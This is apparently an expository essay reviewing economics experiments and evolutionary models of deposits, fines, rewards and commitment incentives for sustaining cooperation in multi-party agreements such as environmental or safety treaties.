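*Exit, Punishment and Rewards in Commons Dilemmas* (Bravo and Squazzoni, 2013) tested what happens when people can avoid an incentive by not taking part. In Brescia, 144 students played in groups of six that changed every round. Each student could pay 10 units to give each of the other five 4 units. If everyone paid, each student gained 10 units overall, and if nobody paid, each got 0. A lone free rider gained 20.

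After ten rounds without incentives, the students played ten more under one of six conditions. An outside authority paid helpers 5 units, fined non-helpers 5 units, or did neither. Since helping cost 10 units, a student would still earn more by not helping under either incentive. In half of the conditions, students could also sit out any round at no cost, but then they received nothing from the others' help.

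| Share of participating students who helped | Everyone had to take part | Students could sit out |
|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 15% | 21% |
| Fine of 5 | 55% | 45% |
| Reward of 5 | 32% | 49% |

The fine worked much better than the reward when everyone had to take part, but the reward worked slightly better when students could sit out. Students sat out 15 per cent of the time under the fine and 2 per cent under the reward. If sitting out counts as not helping, the gap widens, with about 38 per cent helping under the fine and 48 per cent under the reward. Being able to sit out made no significant difference when there was no incentive.

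The fine drove some students away, since a free rider in a full group with only one helper received 4 units but was fined 5, which was worse than sitting out. Students who had helped less in the opening ten rounds sat out more often. Even so, those who stayed helped somewhat less than students who had no choice, though the difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Bravo and Squazzoni had expected the absences to leave a more cooperative group, partly because of an evolutionary model by Sasaki and colleagues.

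The reward's effect is harder to explain. Hardly anyone sat out, so the option to leave can't have raised cooperation by removing free riders. Bravo and Squazzoni attribute the increase to framing. They suggest that a reward together with the freedom to leave led students to expect good intentions from those who stayed, and so to expect more from helping. But they did not measure what students expected. Each condition was run in a single session of 24 students who kept meeting in new combinations, so a few unusually generous people could have influenced the whole session. The rise from 32 to 49 per cent comes from comparing two such sessions and needs replication.

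Students in the experiment also had less reason to leave than parties to a safety agreement do, because those who sat out lost the benefit of the others' help. A party outside a safety agreement keeps that benefit, so fining members should drive away more participants than it did in Brescia.

In *When Does Informal Enforcement Work?*, an experiment in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, participants could free ride in two ways, roughly equivalent to staying out of an environmental treaty and breaking it after joining. Enforcing compliance improved it only when there was also enforcement against staying out, in which case compliance rose significantly. Outsiders may even help enforce an agreement. In *Paying to Punish on a free ride*, McEvoy found that free riders outside a coalition were as likely as its members to penalise a member that broke its terms.

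### Deposits that parties get back

Collecting a fine from a sovereign state is difficult because the state can refuse to pay. A refundable deposit avoids this problem because each party pays it into a neutral fund before the agreement starts. The fund returns the deposit only if the party complies, so a party that breaks the agreement is in effect fined, and one that complies receives a payment.

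If each of the five parties pays a deposit of 0.7, the payoffs are the same as under the earlier fine of 0.7. When the others comply, a party nets 1 by complying and 0.9 by cheating. Any deposit above 0.6 makes complying more profitable than cheating, whatever the others do. *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions* (Gerber and Wichardt, 2007) gives the general condition that the deposit must exceed (a − b)c, where c is the party's required contribution, a its cost per unit and b its own benefit per unit. Here that is (1 − 0.4) × 1 = 0.6.

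Like the fine, the deposit gives a party no reason to sign up if the other four will go ahead without it. *Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions* (Gerber and Wichardt, 2009) solves this by making the agreement conditional on everyone paying the deposit. If any party refuses, the fund returns every deposit and the parties play the ordinary game, in which nobody contributes and each gets 0. A party therefore gets 1 by paying and 0 by refusing if the other four pay, and 0 either way if any of them refuses. Paying the deposit is never the worse choice, provided that the parties afterwards behave as the theory predicts.

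If the fund keeps 10 per cent of each deposit of 0.7 to cover its running costs, a compliant party nets 0.93 and a cheat still nets 0.9, so compliance remains better. But a party that pays in while another refuses now loses 0.07. If each party expects the others to refuse, all will refuse, even though they would all be better off if everyone paid.

A larger difficulty is that parties need money for the deposit and the precaution at the same time. In the example, the precaution costs 1 and the deposit must be more than 0.6. Gerber and Wichardt suggest splitting an ambitious agreement into stages. With ten equal stages, each party would need a deposit of just over 0.06 at a time, and could reuse it for the next stage after complying.

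They also argue that the fund can be weaker than an institution that collects fines. It must resist demands to return forfeited money, but it can require a party to prove that it complied before returning its deposit, whereas an ordinary enforcer would have to prove a violation. Someone still has to judge the evidence, and mistakes are expensive. *Enforcing compliance with international environmental agreements using a deposit-refund system* (McEvoy, 2013) extends the theory to imperfect monitoring. If inspectors in the five-party example catch half of all cheats and wrongly accuse a tenth of those that comply, cheating raises the chance of losing the deposit by only 40 percentage points. The deposit must then exceed 1.5 to outweigh the temptation of 0.6, and a party that complies can expect to lose about 0.15 through false accusations.

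*Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2013) tested deposits in the laboratory. Participants first decided whether to join an agreement and pay a deposit. If enough joined, the members chose their contributions, and those who complied got their deposits back. If too few joined, those who had paid got their deposits back and everyone played without an agreement. Groups achieved nearly all of the possible gains when the agreement required everyone to join, but deposits were far less effective, and sometimes made matters worse, when it required only some participants to join.

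The payoffs may explain this. If the five-party pact takes effect once three have joined, each of the three nets 0.2, while the two outsiders net 1.2 each. None of the three can gain by withdrawing, because the pact would collapse, but everyone would rather be one of the two outside. McEvoy notes in *Not it* that, in theory, the parties should race to be among the first to opt out, leaving the rest to bear the cost. Even if three do join and comply, the five together gain 3 units instead of a possible 5. The deposit makes members comply but does not reduce the advantage of staying out.

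Making members pay for enforcement increases that advantage. McEvoy, Murphy and colleagues (2008) found that groups provided less of the public good when coalition members could break their commitments and had to pay for enforcement. This was partly because a coalition then needed more members to be worth joining, and partly because many members cheated anyway. Provision rose significantly when the coalition could form only if everyone joined.

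The size of the deposit may matter less than the theory implies. In Cherry and McEvoy's *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements* (2017), deposits too small to remove the temptation to break the agreement still helped participants cooperate, and the agreements remained highly effective when the benefits were uncertain. Cherry and McEvoy think paying a deposit helps parties coordinate. Someone who intends to contribute only if the others do can be somewhat reassured by seeing them pay. The votes for weak penalties in Innsbruck may have worked for the same reason.

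### Parties that would rather not pay in

One objection to deposits is that the parties most tempted to cheat won't pay them. The agreement would then bind only the parties that already intended to comply.

Gerber and Wichardt's rule answers part of this objection. A party that would prefer to cheat while the other four comply cannot do so by refusing to pay, because its refusal cancels the agreement. It gets 1 if it pays and complies and 0 if it refuses, so even a completely selfish party pays. The rule has no effect on a party that gains less from the agreement than it spends on complying. If one of the five gained only 0.1 from each precaution instead of 0.4, it would receive 0.5 from universal compliance at a cost of 1. It would refuse to pay, and the other four would lose the agreement. Such a party would need a separate payment for joining.

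Some parties with a strong temptation to cheat will pay the deposit and cheat anyway. Suppose the precaution costs one party 1.8 instead of 1. If everyone complies, that party nets 0.2, so it wants the agreement. If it cheats, it gains 1.6 and forfeits its deposit of 0.7, which leaves 0.9, so it will pay the deposit and cheat. A deposit of 1.5 would prevent this, since cheating would then leave only 0.1, and the party would still prefer paying and complying to having no agreement. The mechanism allows a different deposit for each party, but setting the deposits requires knowing each party's costs, and a party with high costs may try to conceal them to get a smaller deposit.

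The answer to the objection also depends on whether the others would give up if one party refused. In the theory, and in Cherry and McEvoy's experiment, a failed agreement leads to the game without deposits. Real parties could try again, and the other four would still gain from a smaller pact. A fifth party that expects them to form one will refuse to pay and wait for its 1.6. Nearly full efficiency in the laboratory therefore shows that deposits work when one refusal ends negotiations, but this may not hold for governments that can reopen them.

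Paying in instalments could make the deposit easier to accept. *Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026) studies agreements that run for a known number of rounds. These are hard to sustain because the parties have nothing left to lose in the last round, so they all cheat. Knowing this, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first round. In the proposed scheme, each party pays a small sum into a neutral fund after every round and gets the total back at the end unless it has cheated. No party has to commit in advance, but if one stops paying, the others stop cooperating.

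Suppose the five-party pact lasts ten rounds, and each party values money 5 per cent less for every round it has to wait. Depositing 0.7 at the start and getting it back at the end costs a party about 0.26 in lost value, while paying in 0.07 per round costs about 0.12. With payments each round, each party has 0.63 in the fund by the last decision, enough to outweigh the temptation of 0.6. Salizzoni and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently long agreements, this kind of scheme can sustain cooperation in a wide class of games, including public goods games.

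Even when parties pay the deposit in instalments, everyone still needs to take part. In the early rounds a party has very little money in the fund, so the main deterrent to cheating is the prospect of losing the others' cooperation. If the other four would carry on without it, that deterrent disappears, and the deposit is too small to replace it.

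## Rewarding first and penalising later: a model of one budget

Unlike a deposit fund, which only has to give back what the parties paid in, an institution with its own budget must divide it between rewarding parties that comply and penalising those that don't. Chen and colleagues found that the best policy in the public goods game is to spend the whole budget on rewards while fewer than half the players contribute, and all of it on penalties once at least half do.

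### Dividing the budget

In their model, players from a very large population meet in random groups of n. The institution has δ to spend per member, so nδ per group. It puts a share w into rewards, which the group's contributors divide equally, and the rest into penalties, which fall equally on the free riders. If k members contribute and both incentives have a leverage of 1, the payoffs are:

- for a contributor, rck/n − c + wnδ/k
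- for a free rider, rck/n − (1 − w)nδ/(n − k)

Let x be the share of contributors in the population. The institution pays out wnδ in rewards if a group contains at least one contributor, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − x)ⁿ. Since the average group has nx contributors, the average contributor receives wδR, where R = [1 − (1 − x)ⁿ]/x. By the same reasoning, the average free rider loses (1 − w)δP, where P = (1 − xⁿ)/(1 − x).

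Without incentives, a free rider is c(1 − r/n) better off than a contributor. The incentives reduce this advantage to:

c(1 − r/n) − δ[wR + (1 − w)P]

This expression is linear in w. If moving 1 per cent of the budget from penalties to rewards helps, moving the next 1 per cent helps just as much, so the institution should move all of it. A mixture can therefore never beat the better of the two pure policies. Rewards are better when R is larger than P. As x rises from 0 to 1, R falls from n to 1 and P rises from 1 to n. They are equal when half the population contributes, whatever the budget or the multiplier r.

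Chen and colleagues illustrate the result with groups of five, c = 1 and r = 2. This is the five-party game, in which the temptation is 0.6. The table shows the budget per head at which contributing becomes worthwhile.

| Share of players who contribute | Rewards only | Penalties only | Switching at half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| 20% | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
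| 80% | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Almost all | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Budgets between 0.12 and 0.6 make up Sasaki's intermediate range, where rewards alone lead to a stable mixture and penalties alone can protect full cooperation but can't create it. The switching policy needs the largest budget at the halfway point, where R and P both equal 1.9375. A budget of 0.6/1.9375, or about 0.31, gets the population past that point.

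A smaller budget doesn't bring a population of defectors to full contribution. Suppose the institution has 1 unit per group of five, or 0.2 per head. Starting from universal defection, rewards raise the share of contributors to only about 26 per cent. Penalties would carry the share to 100 per cent if it exceeded about 74 per cent, but between 26 and 74 per cent it falls back to 26. Temporarily raising the budget to just over 0.31 per head would let the share rise through this range to 100 per cent, and afterwards a little over 0.12 would be enough to keep everyone contributing.

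If penalties have more leverage than rewards, the institution should switch earlier. With a leverage of 1.5 for penalties and 1 for rewards, the formula gives a switch at about 38 per cent and a necessary budget of about 0.25.

### What it costs, and what happens among neighbours

Chen and colleagues also compared how much an institution spends under each policy. To establish full cooperation, it spent about as much on penalties alone as on rewards alone, and considerably less if it switched from rewards to penalties. To restore full cooperation after a single player defected, it spent 1,000 to 100,000 times more with rewards than with penalties or the switching policy. Cooperation recovered about as quickly under all three policies.

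The ratio is so large mostly because the population is large. One version of the model has 10,000 players and 10,000 overlapping groups, with each player in five groups. If one player defects, an institution that uses penalties pays in five groups, while one that uses rewards pays in all 10,000. The difference would be far smaller in a pact of five parties. The comparison also leaves out the institution's running costs.

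In this version, the players sit on a square grid, interact with their four nearest neighbours and tend to copy neighbours who earn more. The institution looks at each neighbourhood separately, so it may reward in one place and penalise in another. Chen and colleagues started with a single contributor among free riders. With rewards alone and a budget of 0.22 per head, contributors spread across the grid in small, broken clusters but never took over. In their penalty-only example, a solid cluster grew until it covered the grid, but the budget was 0.75. The switching policy achieved full cooperation with 0.22, less than the 0.31 needed when groups form at random. Rewards first created scattered clusters. Once some neighbourhoods passed the halfway mark, penalties made those clusters solid and helped them expand, in what Chen and colleagues call a "booster stage".

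An institution that knew the local share of contributors established cooperation more easily than one that knew only the population-wide average. For an agreement among many parties, this favours regional bodies that can switch from rewards to penalties before the rest of the world is ready.

### People switch too, but in the opposite circumstances

Participants in laboratory experiments also tend to reward first and penalise later. Chen and colleagues point out that participants usually switch while contributions are falling, whereas the best policy in the model is to switch while they are rising. They cite a study in which team leaders who often saw complete free riding were more likely to switch from rewards to penalties. In the model, this is the worst time to switch, because the penalties are spread across so many free riders that each one is hardly affected.

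Chen and colleagues leave open whether the participants were making a mistake, but there is a good case that they weren't. The model's players copy whoever is earning more, so a penalty affects behaviour only after someone has received it, whereas students in a laboratory can also respond to the threat of a penalty.

People may also respond to incentives less directly than the model assumes. *The dynamics of human behavior in the public goods game* (Dong, Zhang and Tao, 2016) examines how contributions change when participants play repeatedly under institutional incentives. On average, participants did not react to the rewards and penalties, and self-interest and other players' behaviour were enough to explain how contributions changed. Models of self-interested players still predicted correctly which incentives would work best, so the ranking of policies is more trustworthy than thresholds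 such as 0.31.

### Five governments instead of thousands of players

The switching rule has a problem when there are only a few parties and they can anticipate the switch. Suppose five governments face an institution that rewards compliance when fewer than three comply and penalises refusal otherwise. Two already comply, and a third is deciding. If the third complies, the institution switches to penalties, so that government receives no reward. If it refuses, the institution is still using rewards, so it faces no penalty. It therefore does better by refusing, which gains it 0.6, and the pact stays at two members however large the budget is.

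The institution can avoid this by choosing its policy before each round, based on the previous one. Getting the third government to comply is still the hardest step. By complying, it either earns a third of the reward budget or avoids a third of the penalty budget, so the whole budget must exceed 1.8, or 0.36 per government, which isn't much more than in the large population.

Penalties may not need rewards if the parties can think ahead. They are weak at the start only because the institution divides them equally among all free riders. It could instead publish an order and impose the whole penalty on the first party in that order that doesn't comply. With a penalty of 0.7, the first government complies whatever the others do. The second can foresee this, so it knows the penalty would fall on it if it didn't comply, and the same reasoning applies down to the fifth. A budget of 0.7 for the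 whole group would then be enough. But every government has to trust the others to reason this way, and the first on the list will presumably object to its position.

Having few parties also matters if governments imitate each other instead of calculating. When the five-party group is the entire population, all members receive the same share of the pot, so a free rider is always 1 unit ahead of a contributor. A government that copies its most successful peer therefore needs an incentive of more than 1 to contribute, while one that works out the effect of its own contribution needs only 0.6.

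In the model, the institution must know who contributed and what share of the population did. Chen and colleagues tested errors by players and by the institution, and their ranking of the three policies stayed the same. But errors make the policy more expensive. If the institution mistakes a tenth of contributors for free riders and a tenth of free riders for contributors, the incentive at the halfway point is a fifth weaker, and the necessary budget rises from 0.31 to about 0.39.

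The assumption that nobody can refuse to take part is harder to drop. While the institution gives rewards, a compliant member of a pact gets something that an outsider doesn't. The switch to penalties removes this reason to join just when there is most to gain by staying outside. In the Brescia experiment, where students could sit out, fines likewise lost their advantage over rewards. To rely on penalties later, an institution has to be able to impose them on outsiders as well, or keep rewarding members enough that they stay.

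### When the shared good can collapse

In the public goods game, each contribution adds the same amount to the pot. Climate protection may work differently, because efforts could achieve almost nothing unless they are large enough to prevent a disaster. In *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas*, Góis, Santos and colleagues (2019) applied the same fixed budget to a game with this feature, the collective-risk dilemma. Each player starts with 1 unit and can contribute 0.1. If too few group members contribute, there is some probability, called the risk, that everyone loses what they have left.

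Suppose five of ten players must contribute and the risk is 0.5. If exactly four others contribute, a player's expected payoff is 0.9 for contributing and 0.5 for refusing. In every other case, contributing lowers that payoff by 0.1. Cooperation can therefore sustain itself at a moderate level even without incentives once enough players contribute, but it is difficult to reach that point.

Góis and colleagues found that rewards lowered the starting barrier, and a large enough reward budget removed it. Penalties barely changed the barrier but raised cooperation once the barrier was passed. Rewards therefore did better when the risk was low, and penalties did slightly better when it was high. The best policy was again to switch from rewards to penalties at half, whatever the risk and however many contributors a group needed.

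The benefit of switching from rewards to penalties depends on the threshold, the number of contributors the group needs. When three out of ten were enough, switching was only slightly better than rewarding throughout. When the group needed seven and the risk was low, neither rewards nor penalties worked well alone, and it became necessary to combine them.

An institution that can't observe compliance precisely might switch at the wrong time. Góis and colleagues found that when risk was low, switching too late did much less harm than switching too early. The ordinary five-party game with a budget of 0.32 per head suggests why. An institution that waits until 70 per cent contribute will never switch, because rewards alone stall at about 52 per cent. If it switches at 30 per cent, its penalties are too weak to raise cooperation further, and cooperation stays at 30 per cent.

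Sun, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Combination of institutional incentives for cooperative governance of risky commons*, reached a different conclusion about the same dilemma. In their model, volunteers contribute to the shared good and pay a further 0.03 towards enforcement, and a group has incentives only if it has enough volunteers. They simulated 100 players in groups of four, where three had to contribute and the risk was 0.2. With rewards alone, 99.87 per cent of groups succeeded, compared with 56.60 per cent with penalties alone, and every mixture of the two did worse than rewards alone.

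Sun and colleagues explain that their budget has no limit, unlike that of Chen and colleagues or Góis and colleagues. Each contributor receives 0.3 however many others do, so the reward per person doesn't shrink as more people contribute, and the institution has no reason to switch to penalties. But if all four members of a group volunteer, they raise 0.12 and receive 1.2 in rewards, which a real institution could pay only with a generous outside donor.

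Sun and colleagues also tested a version in which the fund is what the volunteers pay in, multiplied by a fixed factor. Rewards still worked better, though the improvement over having no incentives was smaller. A likely reason, which they suggest but did not test, is that volunteers who fund rewards receive a share of them, whereas those who fund penalties get nothing back directly.

*A new electoral bottom-up model of institutional governance* (Garrido, Santos and colleagues, 2025) lets the members who fund enforcement decide by majority whether to reward or penalise. Groups had eight members, of whom six had to contribute and at least two had to fund the institution. The researchers looked for the risk at which about half the groups succeeded. A lower figure means the institution works even when the danger gives players less reason to contribute.

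| Type of institution | Risk at which about half the groups succeed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.755 |
| Penalties only | 0.695 |
| Rewards only | 0.675 |
| Chosen by vote | 0.640 |

The differences are modest but consistent with the model of Góis and colleagues. Having both rewards and penalties available works better than having only one, and it is mainly rewards that get cooperation started. At a risk of 0.8, populations that began with almost everyone defecting escaped that state about five times as often through a rise in members who wanted to reward as through a rise in those who wanted to penalise.

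No incentive can make up for a rule that requires too little. In *The paradigm of tax-reward and tax-punishment strategies*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) modelled a shared resource, such as grazing land, with a quota for each user. A tax on all users paid for either rewards or penalties. When the permitted use depleted the resource faster than it regrew, the resource ran out even though both rewards and penalties produced full compliance.

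### Getting a penalty fund started

Chen and colleagues assume the institution already has a budget. They checked that the results don't change if every player pays an equal fee, since contributors and free riders then lose the same amount. Góis and colleagues also assume a funded institution already exists, but acknowledge that players might not fund it if given the choice. Voluntary funding brings back the second-order free rider problem, which is worst for penalties. The first player to pay into a penalty fund in a large population of free riders doesn't noticeably change anyone's behaviour.

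In *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods*, Sasaki, Uchida and Chen (2015) found that a reward fund can get a penalty fund past this stage. Players in their model can contribute only to the public good, or also pay into one of the two funds. They can also free ride or, in one version, stay out. A multiplier increases payments into the reward fund, as a donor might match gifts to a charity. All contributors share the multiplied total, but those who also finance penalties receive an extra share.

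Without the reward fund, a few players who finance penalties always die out. With it, the population moves through several stages:

1. Players who finance rewards can spread among free riders because they receive part of the rewards themselves.
2. The extra share then makes it worthwhile to finance penalties.
3. Once enough players do so, the penalties make free riding unprofitable, and financing penalties becomes more profitable than financing rewards.
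4. The reward fund disappears, and everyone contributes to both the public good and the penalty fund.

Rewards again come first and penalties later, as in the policy of Chen and colleagues, but no central planner decides when to switch. Sasaki and colleagues compare this to subsidies for low-emission cars that expire once the cars are widely used.

The final stage lasts only if the fund also penalises players who contribute to the public good but don't pay for enforcement. Otherwise these players do better than the ones who pay, the penalty fund shrinks, and free riding returns. A treaty would therefore have to treat unpaid dues as a violation. The result also holds when players can stay out, but outsiders in the model earn a small fixed amount and get no benefit from the public good, whereas outsiders to a safety agreement would benefit from it.

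The extra share for players who finance penalties rewards enforcement as well as compliance. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) found support for this approach in a model where some players reward or penalise each other at their own expense. An institution that paid those players substantially raised cooperation and total welfare. Paying players who cooperated but took no part in enforcement had little effect. Penalising the enforcers, as a government might do to discourage vigilantes, reduced cooperation and welfare.

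### Spending as little as possible, or leaving everyone better off

Chen and colleagues fix the budget and let the size of each incentive vary with the number of recipients. *Cost optimisation of hybrid institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations* (Duong, Durbac and Han, 2023) instead fixes the size of each incentive and lets the total cost vary. The institution uses rewards or penalties, whichever costs less at the time. In the earlier five-party example with incentives of 0.7, this institution never pays more than 1.4 in a round, whereas one that only rewards can pay 3.5.

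Duong and colleagues proved that choosing in this way never costs more than using one instrument throughout. If rewards and penalties have equal leverage, the institution again switches from rewards to penalties when half the parties comply. If penalties have three times the leverage of rewards, it switches when a quarter comply. As in the other models, it has to know how many parties are complying at each point.

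When players in the model respond strongly to differences in payoff, the smallest incentive that achieves a given level of cooperation can cost more in total than a larger one, presumably because the population spends more time in a mixed state that requires payments. This is a reason not to start with token incentives and raise them gradually, at least for parties that react quickly.

Keeping the institution's spending low is a narrow aim, however, because it ignores what recipients gain from rewards and lose through penalties. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, May 2026) therefore measures the total payoff of all players minus what the institution spends.

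On this measure, the best incentive is usually zero or close to the amount that cancels the free rider's advantage. Rewards nearly always do better than penalties, and with 100 players and equal leverage, they do so whenever the leverage is above about 0.09. The best penalty was often zero. To find a case where penalising was clearly worthwhile, the researchers had to assume that cooperation produced 25 times what it cost. If rewards have a leverage above 1, then beyond some point welfare keeps rising as the institution hands out more. This has little to do with cooperation and happens because the rewards themselves have become a source of income, as in the Boston experiment.

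These results probably make penalties look worse than they are. Nguyen and colleagues add up welfare only while the population contains both contributors and free riders, so they leave out the later period when everyone complies and penalties cost nothing. Rewards with a leverage below 1 would keep losing money during that period. For an agreement that should last for decades, it could easily matter more than the transition.

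The measure also includes only the players' own payoffs. If a breach could harm people who aren't parties to the agreement, the institution would need to separately require a minimum level of compliance. Nguyen and colleagues show that the institution may then need a larger incentive than is best for the players. The parties may therefore prefer weaker enforcement than everyone else would want.

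## Paying parties to join and paying them to comply: a model of commitments

A fine for breaking an agreement doesn't apply to a party that never signed it. Han modelled this problem with players who first decide whether to join an agreement and then whether to cooperate. An institution can spend money to influence either decision. With a large enough budget, rewarding compliance promoted cooperation better than penalising violations. Setting aside part of the budget for players willing to join improved the results of both approaches.

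### Two decisions and eight strategies

Two players play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as before (1 each if both cooperate, 0 each if both defect, and, if only one defects, 2 for the defector and −1 for the other). Before they play, each can accept or refuse a commitment to cooperate. If both accept, the commitment takes effect and they split the cost of arranging it, ε, equally. If either refuses, they play without the commitment or its cost.

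A strategy specifies whether to accept, what to do if the commitment forms, and what to do if it doesn't. That makes eight strategies, four of which accept:

- Conditional cooperators cooperate if the commitment forms and defect if it doesn't.
- Unconditional cooperators cooperate either way.
- False signers defect either way.
- The fourth type defects under a commitment and cooperates without one, which is rarely a good idea.

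The other four strategies refuse, so a commitment never forms for them and what they would have done under one makes no difference. In practice, two of them always cooperate and two always defect. The two that defect, called refusers from here on, are the main rivals of the conditional cooperators.

Conditional cooperators do well because someone who refuses can't exploit them. When they meet a refuser, both defect and get 0. An unconditional cooperator who meets a refuser loses 1, and the refuser gets 2.

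### Why a reward does more than a penalty

Suppose arranging the commitment costs 1, so each player pays 0.5. The institution has a budget u of 2 per player, which it uses either to give 2 to each signer who complies or to take 2 from each signer who defects.

| What the player does | What the partner does | No incentive | Reward of 2 | Penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs and cooperates | Signs and cooperates | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
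| Signs and defects | Signs and cooperates | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Signs and cooperates | Signs and defects | −1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Signs and defects | Signs and defects | −0.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| Refuses and defects | Defects | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without incentives, a signer gains 1 by defecting, whatever the partner does, so the commitment alone changes nothing. The reward and the penalty each turn this gain into a loss of 1, so they are equivalent for a player who has already signed, as in Oliver's result.

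Rewards and penalties differ for a player deciding whether to sign. A player who refuses gets 0 in every column. Two players who sign and comply each get 2.5 under rewards but only 0.5 under penalties, because the penalty adds nothing to the payoff of a player who complies. The reward for compliance therefore also rewards joining.

By the same reasoning, players prefer to refuse the commitment if its cost, ε, is too high. Under penalties, a complying pair earns 1 − ε/2 each, which is more than 0 only if ε is below 2. Under rewards, each earns 1 − ε/2 + 2, so compliance can prevail as long as ε is below 6. At ε = 3, complying leaves each player with −0.5 under penalties and 1.5 under rewards.

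The gap between 2 and 6 makes rewards look better than they are. The two players gain only 2 between them by cooperating, so a commitment that costs more than 2 to arrange leaves them worse off than no agreement, unless someone else makes up the difference. Penalties stop sustaining the commitment at exactly that point, while rewards keep it going with the institution's money. Spending that money could still be sensible for a safety agreement, which may protect many people who aren't parties to it.

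Rewards also have an advantage when the commitment costs little. Players in these models are more likely to copy others who earn more than they do, and the probability rises with the difference. At a typical setting, a player copies someone who earns 0.5 more about 51 per cent of the time, and someone who earns 2.5 more about 56 per cent of the time. If the institution rewards conditional cooperators, they earn more and so spread more reliably among refusers.

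### Paying for signatures

Han then divides the budget, giving a share α to players who are willing to join and using the remaining (1 − α)u to reward compliance or penalise violations. A willing player receives the first payment even if the partner refuses.

To see what this does, suppose conditional cooperators and refusers are equally common. Conditional cooperators earn more on average if ε is below 2 + 2(1 + α)u under rewards, or below 2 + 4αu under penalties. With u = 2, this gives:

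| Share of budget spent on joining | Highest cost with rewards for compliance | Highest cost with penalties for violation | A signer's gain from complying instead of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 25% | 7 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 40% | 7.6 | 5.2 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 8 | 6 | 0 |

Paying players to join helps more under penalties than under rewards. Under rewards, a player who signs and complies with a willing partner collects the whole budget of 2 however the institution divides it. Moving money to the joining payment matters only when the partner refuses, since the player would then otherwise receive nothing. Under penalties, a compliant player receives nothing from the institution without a joining payment, whether or not the partner refuses.

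The last column shows the limit on how much can go to joining. The money left for compliance, (1 − α)u, must be more than the temptation of 1. With a budget of 2, the share spent on joining must therefore stay below one half.

If the institution spends 75 per cent of its budget on joining, each willing player gets 1.5, and only 0.5 is left to reward compliance. With a commitment cost of 1, two false signers then net 1 each, the same as two players who cooperate without any institution. Refusers get 0, so they have good reason to sign, but signers have no good reason to cooperate. The institution would pay out 3 units per pair for an agreement that nobody keeps, even though everyone has signed it, so the number of signatures would be a misleading measure of its success.

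With a larger budget of 4 units per player, the limit on the share for joining rises to 75 per cent. In both cases, the institution needs slightly more than 1 unit for compliance and can spend the rest on joining. Han concludes that ensuring participation is as important as improving compliance, but an institution with a small budget has to fund compliance first.

False signing is profitable because the institution pays for a signature before it knows whether the signer will comply. With a refundable deposit, the party pays first and gets its money back only after it has complied. Delaying the joining payment until a party had complied would also deter false signers, but the payment would then be an ordinary reward for compliance and would no longer help a party that was willing to join before anyone else was.

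### How mistakes can help

Han's most surprising result is that cooperation increased when players sometimes made mistakes about joining, even though a commitment fails whenever a willing player refuses by accident.

The payoffs suggest an explanation. If everyone signs and complies, and nobody makes mistakes, every commitment forms, so it never matters what players would have done without one. Unconditional cooperators then earn as much as conditional ones and can become common by chance. Once they are common, a refuser can earn 2 from each of them. In the example with a penalty and a commitment cost of 1, signers earn only 0.5 from each other, so refusers spread and cooperation collapses. Rewards give more protection because signers earn 2.5 from each other, so a rare refuser would fall behind.

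Now suppose every player makes the wrong decision about joining 5 per cent of the time. About 10 per cent of commitments between willing players then fail. When this happens, conditional cooperators defect, and an unconditional cooperator who meets one loses 1. Unconditional cooperators therefore lose about 0.1 per encounter on average, which is enough to keep them from becoming common, so the population keeps its defence against refusers. Mistakes also bring some refusers into the commitment by accident, where they can be penalised if they defect.

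This can only work up to a point, because if players made the wrong decision half the time, three quarters of the commitments between willing players would fail. Something similar may still happen in real agreements, since members that have never dealt with an outsider may stop being prepared to treat outsiders differently from members.

### Who pays, and how much a penalty hurts

Han gives the institution the same budget per player for rewards and for penalties, but if everyone complied, it would spend nothing on penalties and 2 per player per encounter on rewards. That is more than the 1 each player gains from cooperation. Chen and colleagues switch to penalties for a related reason.

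As in the five-party game, a reward that signers fund themselves gives them no extra reason to join. A tax of 2 on all players would preserve the incentive, but only because it would in effect penalise refusers, who would pay it and get nothing back.

A cheaper option is to pay for joining and penalise violations. With a joining payment of 0.5 and a penalty of 1.5, the institution spends 0.5 per player when everyone complies, a quarter of what it would spend on rewards. Han's model includes this combination but never uses rewards and penalties together to enforce compliance.

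The model also assumes that rewards and penalties have the same leverage, so a unit spent on penalties hurts a party only as much as a unit spent on rewards helps it. This is partly why rewards do better than penalties in Han's comparison. If penalties had a leverage of 3, a third of a unit would offset the temptation to defect, and the institution could spend almost 1.67 of its 2 units on paying parties to join. Conditional cooperators would then do better than refusers at any commitment cost below about 8.7, whereas the best division with compliance rewards at a leverage of 1 allows a cost of up to 8.

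The assumption that there are only two players is the hardest to carry over to a treaty. With two players, there is no agreement if one refuses, so a refuser can't benefit from a commitment between others. In the five-party game, a party that stays out nets 1.6 if the other four go ahead, so it would take much more than a small joining payment to bring that party in. *Evolution of commitment in the spatial public goods game through institutional incentives* (Flores and Han, 2024) extends the approach to groups, in which a commitment forms once the number of willing members reaches a threshold. As with deposits, any threshold below full membership lets some members leave the commitment to the others.

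### Two firms that should choose differently

The best way to divide the budget depends on how tempting it is to break the agreement. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (Ogbo, Song and Han, 2025) applies the same approach to two firms that choose between a high-profit and a low-profit technology. If both choose the same one, they share its market. They can commit to choosing different technologies, with the firm that gets the high-profit one compensating the other so that both earn the same. A firm can break this commitment by taking the high-profit technology and not paying the compensation.

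Ogbo and colleagues studied two versions, in both of which the commitment cost 1 to arrange.

| Earnings before the cost of the commitment | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only firm with the high-profit technology | 5 | 2 |
| Only firm with the low-profit technology | 1 | 1 |
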